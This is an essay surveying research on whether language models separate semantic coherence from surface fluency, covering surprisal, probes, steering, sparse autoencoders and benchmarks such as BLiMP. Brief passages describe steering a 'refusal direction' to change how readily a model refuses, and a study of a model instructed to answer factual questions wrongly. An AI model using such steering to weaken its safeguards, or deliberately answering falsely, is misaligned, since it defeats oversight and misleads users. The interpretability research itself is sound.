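# Whether Language Models Separate Semantic Coherence from Surface Fluency

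## The distinctions at issue and the tools that test them

Surface fluency is how well formed and natural a text sounds, and semantic coherence is whether its meanings fit together. People can usually tell the two apart, but it is less clear whether language models do. Models learn mostly by predicting the next word in existing text, nearly all of which is both fluent and coherent. A model might have an internal marker of coherence, or it might only detect that certain text is improbable.

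The classic demonstration that form and meaning come apart is decades older than the models. The linguist Noam Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, compared two arrangements of the same five words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky wanted to show that grammaticality is different from both meaningfulness and statistical likelihood. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal are both nonsense, yet any speaker of English recognises that only the first is grammatical, so a sentence can be grammatical without making sense. Chomsky also assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English discourse. He reasoned that a statistical model would therefore reject both on the same grounds, although later models do give the reversal a lower probability. Speakers read the grammatical string with ordinary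 sentence intonation and the reversal like a list of unrelated words, and they remember the grammatical one far more easily. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues note in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018) that word frequency cannot explain these differences, because both strings contain the same words.

As Adger (2017) points out in *The Autonomy of Syntax*, a sentence can also be ungrammatical but easy to interpret, such as "The child seems sleeping." Adger also corrects a common misreading of Chomsky, who claimed that syntax cannot be reduced to probability or meaning, not that it is unconnected to them. The same standard seems right for language models, where a representation of coherence may correlate with probability as long as probability does not account for all of it.

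Konvička, in *Colorless green ideas and the others*, traces nonsense of this kind to around 1300, when Thomas of Erfurt held that "categorical cape" is grammatical though semantically deviant. Konvička distinguishes such examples from Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, in which made-up words fill a real grammatical frame ("The gostak distims the doshes"). The two kinds of sentence suit different experiments because the words in Chomsky's sentence have meanings that clash, while "gostak" has no meaning.

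### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Grammaticality is whether a sentence obeys the rules of its language, as in "The keys are here" but not "The keys is here". Predictability is how expected the words are. After "She put the letter in an", the word "envelope" is far more predictable than "urn", though both are grammatical and make sense. The everyday notion of fluency mixes these two, since a text may read smoothly because its grammar is right, its phrasing is familiar, or both.

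Plausibility depends on what tends to happen in the world. "The patient pulled out the dentist's tooth" is implausible because it describes something that could happen but almost never does. A semantic anomaly is a clash of meanings in a grammatical sentence, as in "baking a cake inside a sigh", where it is hard to say what event the words would describe. Discourse coherence is how well sentences fit together. It is missing from "The shop burned to the ground on Monday. On Tuesday Ana unlocked its door and switched on the lights", even though each sentence is fine alone.

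| | Coherent | Incoherent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent | Maya baked a cake in the oven and served it to her guests. | Maya baked a cake inside a sigh and served it to her guests. |
| Clumsy | Maya have bake cake in oven, then she give it to guest. | Maya have bake cake inside sigh, then she give it to guest. |

The fluent but incoherent cell matters most here, and it is also the hardest to fill without making the sentence less fluent. "Sigh" is a very surprising word in that position, so the sentence loses some predictability along with its sense. It is easier to keep the wording ordinary when the contradiction is between sentences, as in the example of the burned shop.

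Linguists often explain semantic anomaly through selectional restrictions, the requirements a word places on what it can combine with. "Buy" requires an animate buyer, so "The laptop bought the student" breaks this restriction. Philosophers call such sentences category mistakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* entry distinguishes their oddness from that of a plain falsehood ("2 + 2 = 5") and of broken grammar ("The ran this").

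Linguists and philosophers disagree about where the restrictions belong. In 1965 Chomsky moved them into syntax. Nouns carried features such as animate or abstract, and verbs specified which features they accept, which made "Sincerity admires the boy" ungrammatical. He argued that English grammar already needs animacy to exclude "the book who is next to the table". The encyclopedia entry lists several objections. "John said that the number two is green" is a good sentence, whereas scrambled words remain ungrammatical when embedded in the same way. "That is green" is odd if the speaker means a number and fine if the speaker means a pen, but grammaticality should not vary with context. Hebrew has a special verb for picking grapes, so the grammar would need a feature for grapes. Most linguists still seem to regard category mistakes as grammatical but meaningless. The philosopher W. V. Quine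 disagreed and attributed that view to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

Experimenters don't have to settle the dispute, but it affects how they should interpret their results. Animacy matters to grammar as well as meaning, so a part of a model that responds to inanimate buyers does not necessarily detect nonsense. The line between anomaly and implausibility is also unclear. For example, "The priest is pregnant" sounds anomalous only to someone who assumes that all priests are men.

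Researchers can't observe grammaticality directly, so they infer it from people's judgments of acceptability. Sprouse and colleagues list several cases where the two diverge. In agreement attraction, for example, people overlook the error in a sentence like "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The usual safeguard is the minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the property under test, so that any difference in the response comes from that property.

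### From tokens to probabilities

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design, each layer has two main parts. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text (only earlier positions, in models that generate text). A feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

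$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The vector for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state of "ideas" in Chomsky's sentence reflects "colorless" and "green" as well.

To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix that yields one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The hidden state typically contains thousands of numbers and may carry a good deal of information that can't be recovered from the probability of a particular sentence. Two equally probable sentences can therefore produce quite different hidden states.

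Three measures summarise the probabilities. For a string of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the log-probability is the sum

$$\log P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The surprisal of a single token is the negative of its term in that sum:

$$s(w_t) = -\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \log P(w_1, \dots, w_T)\right)$$

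Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a string the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The string's probability is their product, 0.001, and its natural logarithm is about −6.9. The surprisals are about 0.7, 2.3 and 3.9. The perplexity is 10, as if the model had chosen among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

String probability shrinks as a text grows, so a long sensible sentence usually scores below a short silly one. Experimenters therefore match the lengths of their texts or average over tokens, as perplexity does. A more serious limitation is that a grammatical error, a rare surname and a contradiction can all produce the same surprisal, so these measures don't show why a word was unexpected.

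### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's hidden states. The experimenter gathers texts with known labels, such as coherent and incoherent, and records the model's hidden states for each. The probe is fitted on some of the texts and its accuracy is measured on the rest. A linear probe computes $w^\top h + b$ and classifies the text as coherent if the result is positive.

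A difference vector needs only two averages:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{coherent}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{incoherent})$$

The projection $v^\top h$ then measures where a new text falls along that direction. The same vector can also serve for steering, in which the experimenter changes the hidden state while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. To remove a direction, the experimenter subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it. Barez and colleagues illustrate the method with refusal. Researchers average the hidden states over prompts that a model refuses, do the same for matched prompts that it answers, and take the difference between the two averages. Moving hidden states along that difference can strongly change how readily the model refuses.

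Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$. Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and its weight $f_i$ is how active the feature is. Researchers can often describe a feature in plain language, and they can remove it by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the hidden state.

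Two further kinds of model put the question to practical use. An LLM judge is a language model whose prompt contains one or more texts and some criteria, and whose output is a score or a preference. A reward model produces a single number $r$ for each response. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which someone preferred A to B, by fitting

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

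They then train another model to earn high rewards. If the reward follows fluency more closely than coherence, that training will favour polished nonsense.

### Four tests of a separate representation

It would take four findings to make a good case that a model represents coherence separately from fluency:

1. A probe or difference vector recovers coherence from the hidden states of texts outside its training set.
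2. String probability does not explain that success.
3. The same direction responds to new kinds of incoherence, and hardly responds when only the grammar or the familiarity of the wording changes.
4. Moving hidden states along the direction changes what the model writes, or how it scores a text, in the expected way.

Decoding alone is weak evidence, partly because a probe that seems to detect grammar or coherence may only be detecting probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear regression can recover much of a text's log-probability from its hidden states.

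*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits grammaticality probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the available set and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability alone should then do no better than chance on held-out sentences. The same design would work for coherence, with improbable coherent texts set against probable incoherent ones. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead credits a representation only with the information it adds beyond a baseline, and string probability would be the natural baseline here.

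The transfer test guards against mistaking coherence for properties that correlate with it, a problem that *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises for probes in general. A direction fitted on sentences with inanimate buyers may have picked up only animacy, in which case it should fail on the burned shop. If it also responds to "The keys is here", it is probably a detector of anything odd. A direction should be called "coherence" only if it works on the burned shop and does not respond to the agreement error.

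The last test has a counterpart in philosophy. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's "use criterion", under which a pattern of activity represents something only if the system uses the information to perform a task. The paper objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the notion less general. The restriction is arguably helpful for coherence, because a model could use information about coherence when it grades an essay but not when it writes one.

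### Why a successful probe does not show use

The experimenter builds the probe, which is not part of the model's own computation. High probe accuracy shows that the information is available at some layer, but not that any later computation uses it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap directly. They studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, while the model was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe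 flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. However, deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared ones.

This result comes from one model on one two-way task, and the contrast was weaker when the team ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half (12.2 percent versus 8.5 percent). But the order of the three groups stayed the same in every check.

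Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects, using patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another input. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object positions, but patching those positions did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little there. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a property.

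Steering comes closer to showing that a model uses a direction, but Barez and colleagues warn that the direction may not work outside the data that produced it, and that adding it may alter several features at once or act through an unintended route. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models anticipate events in stories, likewise treats the selectivity of such interventions as an open question. Selectivity is especially hard to show for coherence, because almost any large enough disturbance will make a model's writing incoherent. Tiwari and colleagues could check that every answer was still a valid True or False. The equivalent for free text is to confirm that grammar and perplexity stay roughly the same, and that a random vector of the same size does not do the same damage.

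## What sentence probability separates and what it mixes together

Chomsky's prediction that a statistical model would reject both of his strings on the same grounds holds for a model that only counts word sequences, because both have a count of zero. Fernando Pereira replied in *Formal Grammar and Information Theory* (2000) with a model that could generalise. Each word points, with certain probabilities, to a small set of hidden classes $c$, and the class determines which words are likely to come next:

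$$P(w_{i+1} \mid w_i) = \sum_c P(w_{i+1} \mid c)\,P(c \mid w_i)$$

The model learns word classes from newspaper text. Even if "green ideas" never occurs there, words used like "green" often precede words used like "ideas", so the model gives the pair some probability. Pereira found that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was about 200,000 times more probable than the same words in reverse order.

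Gulordava and colleagues took the idea further in *Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically* (2018). They studied recurrent networks, an earlier design than the transformer, which read a text word by word and carry a running summary forward. They tested whether a network gave the correct form of a verb more probability than the wrong one when other words separated the verb from its subject. To remove any help from meaning, they replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical type, producing sentences like "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously". The networks still predicted agreement reliably in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, and in Italian they came close to human performance.

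In both experiments, all the sentences are nonsense and only the grammar varies. The results show that probability responds to grammar even when the sentences make no sense. They don't show whether it also responds to nonsense when the grammar is correct, which is harder to test.

### Why pairs work where single sentences fail

An ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. Futrell (2026), in *What can language models tell us about language?*, gives an example from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The ungrammatical "Snails died the old" has a probability of about $2^{-49}$, while the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" has a probability of about $2^{-55}$. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times more probable, presumably because its words are more common.

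Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox (2025) found a far larger gap between two sentences that begin with "The key to the cabinets". One continues ungrammatically with "are on the table", while the other is a much longer, grammatical sentence about a key so rusty that it no longer fits into its lock.

GPT-2 gives one of the two sentences 146 trillion times the probability of the other. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* repeats the figure and says that it favours the second sentence, the grammatical one. That is almost certainly a slip, since it contradicts the argument in the same passage that the first is likelier. A rough calculation also favours the first. Both sentences open with the same five words, so the ratio depends only on the endings. For the second sentence to be 146 trillion times likelier, "are on the table" and its full stop would need a probability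 below one in 146 trillion, or about 0.15 percent per token on average, even if GPT-2 were certain of every word in the second ending. "On the table" is too common a phrase for that, and the second ending, which is longer, is far from certain. The ungrammatical sentence must therefore be the likelier one, mainly because it is short and describes something commonplace.

Futrell also reports a matched comparison, in which GPT-2 gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty". This ratio is far smaller than 146 trillion, but it is much better evidence about grammar because so little else differs between the two sentences.

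Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why matching works. They treat a string $s$ as the product of two hidden variables. One is the message $m$ that someone wants to express, and the other is whether the wording follows the grammar ($g = 1$) or contains an error ($g = 0$):

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

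They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, that errors occur with a small probability $\epsilon$, and that an error usually yields something close to the correct wording. For a grammatical sentence $s$ and an ungrammatical version $s'$ of the same message $m^*$, the sum then reduces to

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m^*)$$

$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m^*) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

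where $A$ is roughly constant and depends on how many errors are possible and how probable the neighbouring messages are. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the cost of the error. If the two sentences express different messages, the difference between the message probabilities remains, and it can be far larger than that cost. For instance, GPT-2 finds the grammatical "The moons emerge" more surprising than "The moon emerge", since people seldom write about several moons.

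This argument does not apply to tests of coherence. "Maya baked a cake in the oven" and "Maya baked a cake inside a sigh" are both grammatical, so in this framework they differ only in $P(m)$. But $P(m)$ also depends on how plausible an event is, how often people discuss it, and how common the names and objects in it are. No pair can hold the message constant while varying whether the message makes sense. Experimenters can at best match everything else that affects $P(m)$, and studies of nonsense differ mostly in how much they match.

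### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) asked whether people and models separate events that could not happen from events that nobody can imagine. They wrote 70 items, each with an opening phrase and several endings. Probable endings are typical, and improbable ones are unusual but break no physical law. Impossible endings conflict with how the world works, while inconceivable endings put an abstract or non-physical noun where the opening calls for a physical thing.

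| Condition | "Baking a cake inside..." | "Washing your hair with..." | Sorted as intended | Mean likelihood rating (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probable | an oven | shampoo | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | detergent | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | a rainbow | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | applause | 83% | 4.2 |

In the first experiment, 149 people saw every item with one of its four endings and labelled it "probable", "improbable", "impossible" or "nonsense". When they disagreed with the intended label, they usually chose a neighbouring one. They labelled improbable events "probable" 36 percent of the time, but "impossible" only 7 percent of the time. They labelled impossible events "nonsense" 24 percent of the time, and inconceivable events "impossible" 16 percent of the time. Some of the confusion comes from the items. As the paper acknowledges,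 washing hair with a rainbow might violate either physics or a selectional restriction that "wash" requires a liquid.

Another 50 people rated how likely someone was to do each thing, using a slider from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable, so people do not seem to sort the two categories by judging likelihood and applying a cut-off. But the slider may have been too coarse, since people could not use it to mark one event as a million times less likely than another when both were near zero.

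Log-probabilities have no such floor. Hu, Sosa and Ullman measured the average surprisal per token of each ending in three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Meta's Llama 3, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. They added a fifth, ungrammatical ending, as in "washing your hair with if". In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable, impossible, inconceivable and ungrammatical endings. Each step remained significant after the team controlled for how often the endings occur in a large corpus. Frequency alone would predict lower surprisal for the inconceivable endings, because they are more common phrases than the others.

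The team also tested a model that predicts from counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text. The probabilities it assigned did not differ reliably at any of the steps from probable to inconceivable endings, and differed only slightly between inconceivable and ungrammatical ones. The transformers must therefore generalise beyond the exact sequences in such a corpus, much as Pereira's model did on a smaller scale.

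The models could separate impossible from inconceivable endings without recognising nonsense, because the endings differ in the kinds of noun they use. The inconceivable endings are nouns such as "sigh", "yesterday", "applause" and "a number", whereas impossible endings such as the freezer and the leaf are physical objects. A model that had learned only that "inside" tends to precede a container, and "using" a tool, would give the inconceivable endings lower probability without representing that the events make no sense. The order of learning fits this simpler explanation. In ten snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model, taken between 2 billion and 2 trillion training tokens, the ungrammatical endings separated first. The gap between impossible and inconceivable endings opened earlier than the gap between improbable and impossible ones, a distinction that seems to need more knowledge of the world.

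Surprisal predicts the human likelihood ratings well across the whole set, but it also varies widely within the impossible and inconceivable conditions, which the averages don't show. Nearly all the human ratings in those conditions are close to zero. A single surprisal value would thus be a poor guide to which kind of event a sentence describes. The hidden states may separate the categories more cleanly, and *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) looks for such a separation using difference vectors between these same categories.

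### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Instead of changing the noun, researchers can keep every word and swap the roles. Carina Kauf and colleagues (2023) did this in *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, with pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Models tended to give the possible version a higher probability. They were less consistent on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where both events are possible but one is more likely.

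The swap is a good control because both sentences contain the same words, so neither rare vocabulary nor an unusual combination of topics can explain the preference. But the impossible sentences all break the same animacy restriction, so success may show only that the models have learned that restriction. The possible sentence is also always typical. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) objected in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that a model might prefer the sentence in which the teacher buys the laptop because the alternative is impossible, or because teachers often buy laptops.

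Michaelov and colleagues separated the two by varying how typical the event is and how closely the last word relates to the rest of the sentence. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the..." has five endings:

- "doctor" is possible, typical and related to the topic.
- "patient" is possible and related, but not typical.
- "guest" is possible but neither typical nor related.
- "medication" is impossible but related.
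- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

The team used 154 English sentence pairs and 57 Mandarin ones for each comparison, and counted a model as correct when it gave the possible sentence a higher probability. The models generally gave the sentence with "doctor" a higher probability than the one with "medication" or "stamp". They did worse when the possible event was atypical, and worse still when the impossible word suited the topic. When both were true, as with "guest" against "medication", every model scored at or below chance, and most scored below it. For example, "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" tended to be more probable than the same sentence ending in "explorer". The models included versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, and the Mandarin results followed the same pattern.

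Larger models were not better at this comparison. The team tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of models with published training snapshots, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On most comparisons, accuracy improved with training, and the larger models ended with the highest accuracy. On the comparison between "guest" and "medication", accuracy never rose above chance, and the larger models tended to get worse as training went on. That trend was observed only in fairly small models trained purely to predict text, so it may not extend to current systems. The test also measured sentence probabilities, and a model might respond differently if asked directly whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

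### How frequency and association can hide an anomaly

Results like these do not show that the models ignore the impossibility. A word's log-probability in a context always splits into two parts:

$$\log P(w \mid \text{context}) = \log P(w) + \text{PMI}(w; \text{context})$$

A word's log probability in context is the sum of two parts. The first reflects how common the word is overall. The second, pointwise mutual information, measures how much the context raises or lowers the word's probability. It depends on both how closely the word relates to the topic and how well it fits the role it has to fill.

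The table below uses invented numbers for endings to "The car was given a parking ticket by the...". It assumes that an inanimate noun always lowers the log-probability by 3 units, so the imaginary model is equally sensitive to every impossible ending.

| Ending | Possible? | Word frequency | Link to topic | Fit with role | Log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| explorer | yes | −11.5 | 0 | 0 | −11.5 |
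| cartographer | yes | −14.5 | 0 | 0 | −14.5 |
| brake | no | −11.5 | +4.5 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| stamp | no | −11.0 | 0 | −3.0 | −14.0 |

"Explorer" scores 2.5 units higher than "stamp", making it about 12 times as probable, so the model passes. "Brake" scores 1.5 units higher than "explorer", making it about 4.5 times as probable, so the model fails. "Brake" receives the same penalty as "stamp" for being an inanimate noun, but its link to cars raises its score by more than the penalty lowers it. "Stamp" also scores slightly higher than "cartographer", because cartographers are rarely mentioned.

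Subtracting word frequency corrects only the second failure. "Cartographer" then scores 0 and "stamp" −3, but "brake" still scores 1.5 higher than "explorer". An experimenter can estimate word frequency from a corpus but has no standard way to divide the remainder into topic and fit. Kauf's role swaps have an advantage here because they leave the words and their topic unchanged.

The statistical analysis by Michaelov and colleagues supports this account. Accuracy rose when the possible word was more frequent, more plausible or more closely related to its context, and fell when the same was true of the impossible word. Each factor had an effect even after controlling for the others. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may rely on typicality and relatedness "rather than actual world knowledge". Their data are equally consistent with a model that has the relevant knowledge but gives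 it too little weight when predicting the next word. The probabilities alone cannot distinguish these explanations because they reflect only the combined effect of all the factors.

### The dispute over probability as evidence of grammar

Linguists have debated the same limitation with regard to grammar. Roni Katzir (2023) wrote that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models, and concluded that they are poor models of human competence. Evelina Leivada and colleagues said in 2024 that people can judge a sentence on its own, while models appear to need a matched sentence to compare it with. If probability reflected grammaticality, they argued, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

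Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold could exist. A language model gives every string a nonzero probability, and these probabilities add up to one, so only finitely many strings can have a probability above any given positive value. Because grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many of them, and infinitely many must be less probable than any particular ungrammatical string. This would be true even of a perfect model of English text.

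They tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Within minimal pairs, the log-probabilities of the good and bad sentences were correlated, as expected if the message the two sentences share largely determines both probabilities. The correlation generally weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning. Differences in probability also correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the two sentences.

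For English, the team then pooled the sentences and checked how well probability sorted them individually. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. AUC never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency, whereas accuracy on the minimal pairs was about 80 percent, so the improvement from matching is real but fairly modest. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap in probability between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is puzzling, since models almost always write grammatical text.

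Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, raised a different objection, that most earlier studies compared only grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, so grammar was the only available explanation for any rise in surprisal. They compared this to inferring from a diner's look of disgust that a dish has too much salt, when too much oregano would produce the same expression. Their own test, on eight models with 50 sentences per condition, compared baseline sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" with versions that had a less frequent ending ("cold beer"), an ungrammatical one ("water cold"), a pragmatically odd one ("cold tears") or a semantically odd one ("cold laptops").

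The semantically odd sentences consistently produced more surprisal than the ungrammatical ones, and the pragmatically odd ones produced about as much, so surprisal did not single out bad grammar. *Shades of Zero* found the opposite order, with ungrammatical endings more surprising than inconceivable ones. The two studies probably disagree because they used different errors. "Water cold" keeps the expected words but reverses them, while "using onto" puts a preposition where almost any noun would be better. Neither bad grammar nor nonsense seems to produce a fixed amount of surprisal.

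Leivada and colleagues are right that a surprisal value alone does not show what caused it. This does not undermine minimal pairs, because they fix the cause in advance. "Cold laptops" changes the message as well as whether the phrase makes sense, so under the framework of Hu and colleagues we would expect a large effect. The objection is more damaging for tests of coherence, because changing coherence unavoidably changes the message.

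Katzir's claim is harder to settle with probabilities, because it is about what a model represents, and probabilities are only the model's output. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* reports that a probe on hidden states predicts grammaticality better than string probability does, but predicts plausibility worse. A model may therefore represent grammaticality and plausibility separately even though its string probabilities combine them.

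## How models represent grammaticality

Katzir's claim is about what models represent, and two studies from 2026 tested it by examining hidden states. Both found that hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that string probability does not explain. Grammar is only one part of surface fluency, and neither study was designed to test coherence. But several of the controls check whether a direction in the hidden states responds to bad grammar and hardly responds to nonsense, which would show that the model represents the two differently.

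### Sentence pairs for testing grammar

Most of this work depends on one benchmark. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, built 67 datasets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, which they grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. Five of them are (with the ellipsis example slightly shortened):

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
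| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |
| Ellipsis | Anne cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few. | Anne cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important. |

A program generated the sentence pairs by filling in linguists' templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Twenty people judged a sample of pairs from every dataset. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4 percent of the pairs, and individuals agreed 88.6 percent of the time. GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 81.5 percent of pairs, while a model that counts sequences of up to five words did so in 61.2 percent.

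The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but this does little harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. Two of the datasets cause a bigger complication because they test whether a verb has an animate subject. BLiMP therefore counts some violations of selectional restrictions as ungrammatical, as Chomsky did in 1965, so a probe fitted on the whole benchmark also learns a little about meaning.

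BLiMP can't show how much plausibility matters, because its plausible and implausible sentences differ in other ways. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) introduced another benchmark, SCaMP, for that comparison. It has a plausible and an implausible version, with the same sentence structures but different words. One plausible pair is "The book on the chair is blue" and "The book was on the chair is blue". McCoy and Griffiths trained an ordinary small network on 8.5 million words of the speech that children hear. On the items without nested phrases, it preferred the grammatical sentence almost as often in implausible pairs (71.2 percent) as in plausible ones (73.2 percent).

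### A probe trained on damaged text

For *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Susan Wang and colleagues trained a probe without using any human judgments of grammar. They took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg books, labelled them grammatical, and damaged each in one of three ways:

- Insertion adds one to five random words, as in "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away."
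- Deletion removes one to five words, so that "What is his usual food, Nelly?" becomes "What his, Nelly?"
- Local shuffling reorders five neighbouring words, as in "Now have discussion shall we some".

The team ran every sentence through a model and recorded the hidden state of the last token, which is usually a full stop. By that point attention has brought in information from the whole sentence. The token is also nearly always the same, so the probe can't succeed by recognising a particular final word.

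The team fitted a linear probe on 80 percent of the data, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They used the rest to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty. The six models had between 1 and 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

The test sentences came from benchmarks that linguists wrote or designed. Besides BLiMP, the team used SyntaxGym and CoLA, which collects example sentences from linguistics publications. Hu and colleagues note that SyntaxGym's designers deliberately avoided implausible sentences. Few of the errors in these benchmarks look like random damage, so the probe had to generalise. The table gives approximate ranges across the six models, with string probability averaged over tokens. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

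| Test | String probability | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLiMP, matched pairs (accuracy) | 75–79% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, pooled sentences (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

The probe did better than probability on every test, most clearly when it had to score sentences one at a time. That fits the framework of Hu and colleagues, in which comparing a matched pair already cancels out the effect of the message and leaves the probe less to improve on. But on the matched pairs that tested ellipsis and anaphor agreement, probability beat the probe in all six models. The probe also beat the models' own answers when the team showed them a few examples and asked whether a sentence was grammatical, although the smallest models may have been bad at following the examples.

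Wang and colleagues found the reverse for plausibility, where string probability did substantially better than the probe. They used pairs from Kauf's study of event knowledge, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle".

This result is informative because the probe could have learned about meaning from its training data. A random word usually damages a sentence's meaning as well as its grammar, as "fringe" does after "tears". If the probe had learned to detect anything strange, it should have carried over better to sentences about strange events. However, an actor winning a battle is only mildly odd, and a detector of gross nonsense might miss it. The labels were also imperfect. When the team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to check 5,000 damaged sentences, it judged about 6 percent of them acceptable.

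### Other languages and small sets of neurons

Wang and colleagues also tested the English probe unchanged on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. It worked best in Gemma-2-9B, where it reached an AUC of 0.83 in Swedish, against 0.66 for string probability, and 0.70 in Japanese, against 0.59. In Russian, the probe reached 0.65, while string probability was slightly worse than guessing. The exception was Dutch minimal pairs, where string probability did better than the probe in all four models tested.

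The probe had seen only English sentences, so memorised English words or word orders can't explain its success in other languages. It must measure something at least partly common to several languages. Probes trained on the other languages transferred much less well, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60 in the one small model tested. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the models' training data and so shapes their hidden states. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because those probes were trained on the foreign-language benchmarks, while the English probe was trained on a large corpus containing damaged sentences.

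Another experiment tested how much of the hidden state the probe needs. The team joined the hidden states from all layers and used a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to exactly zero, leaving only the most useful neurons (here, single numbers in the hidden states). A probe restricted to about 10 neurons, or 0.01 percent of the total, still worked well on BLiMP.

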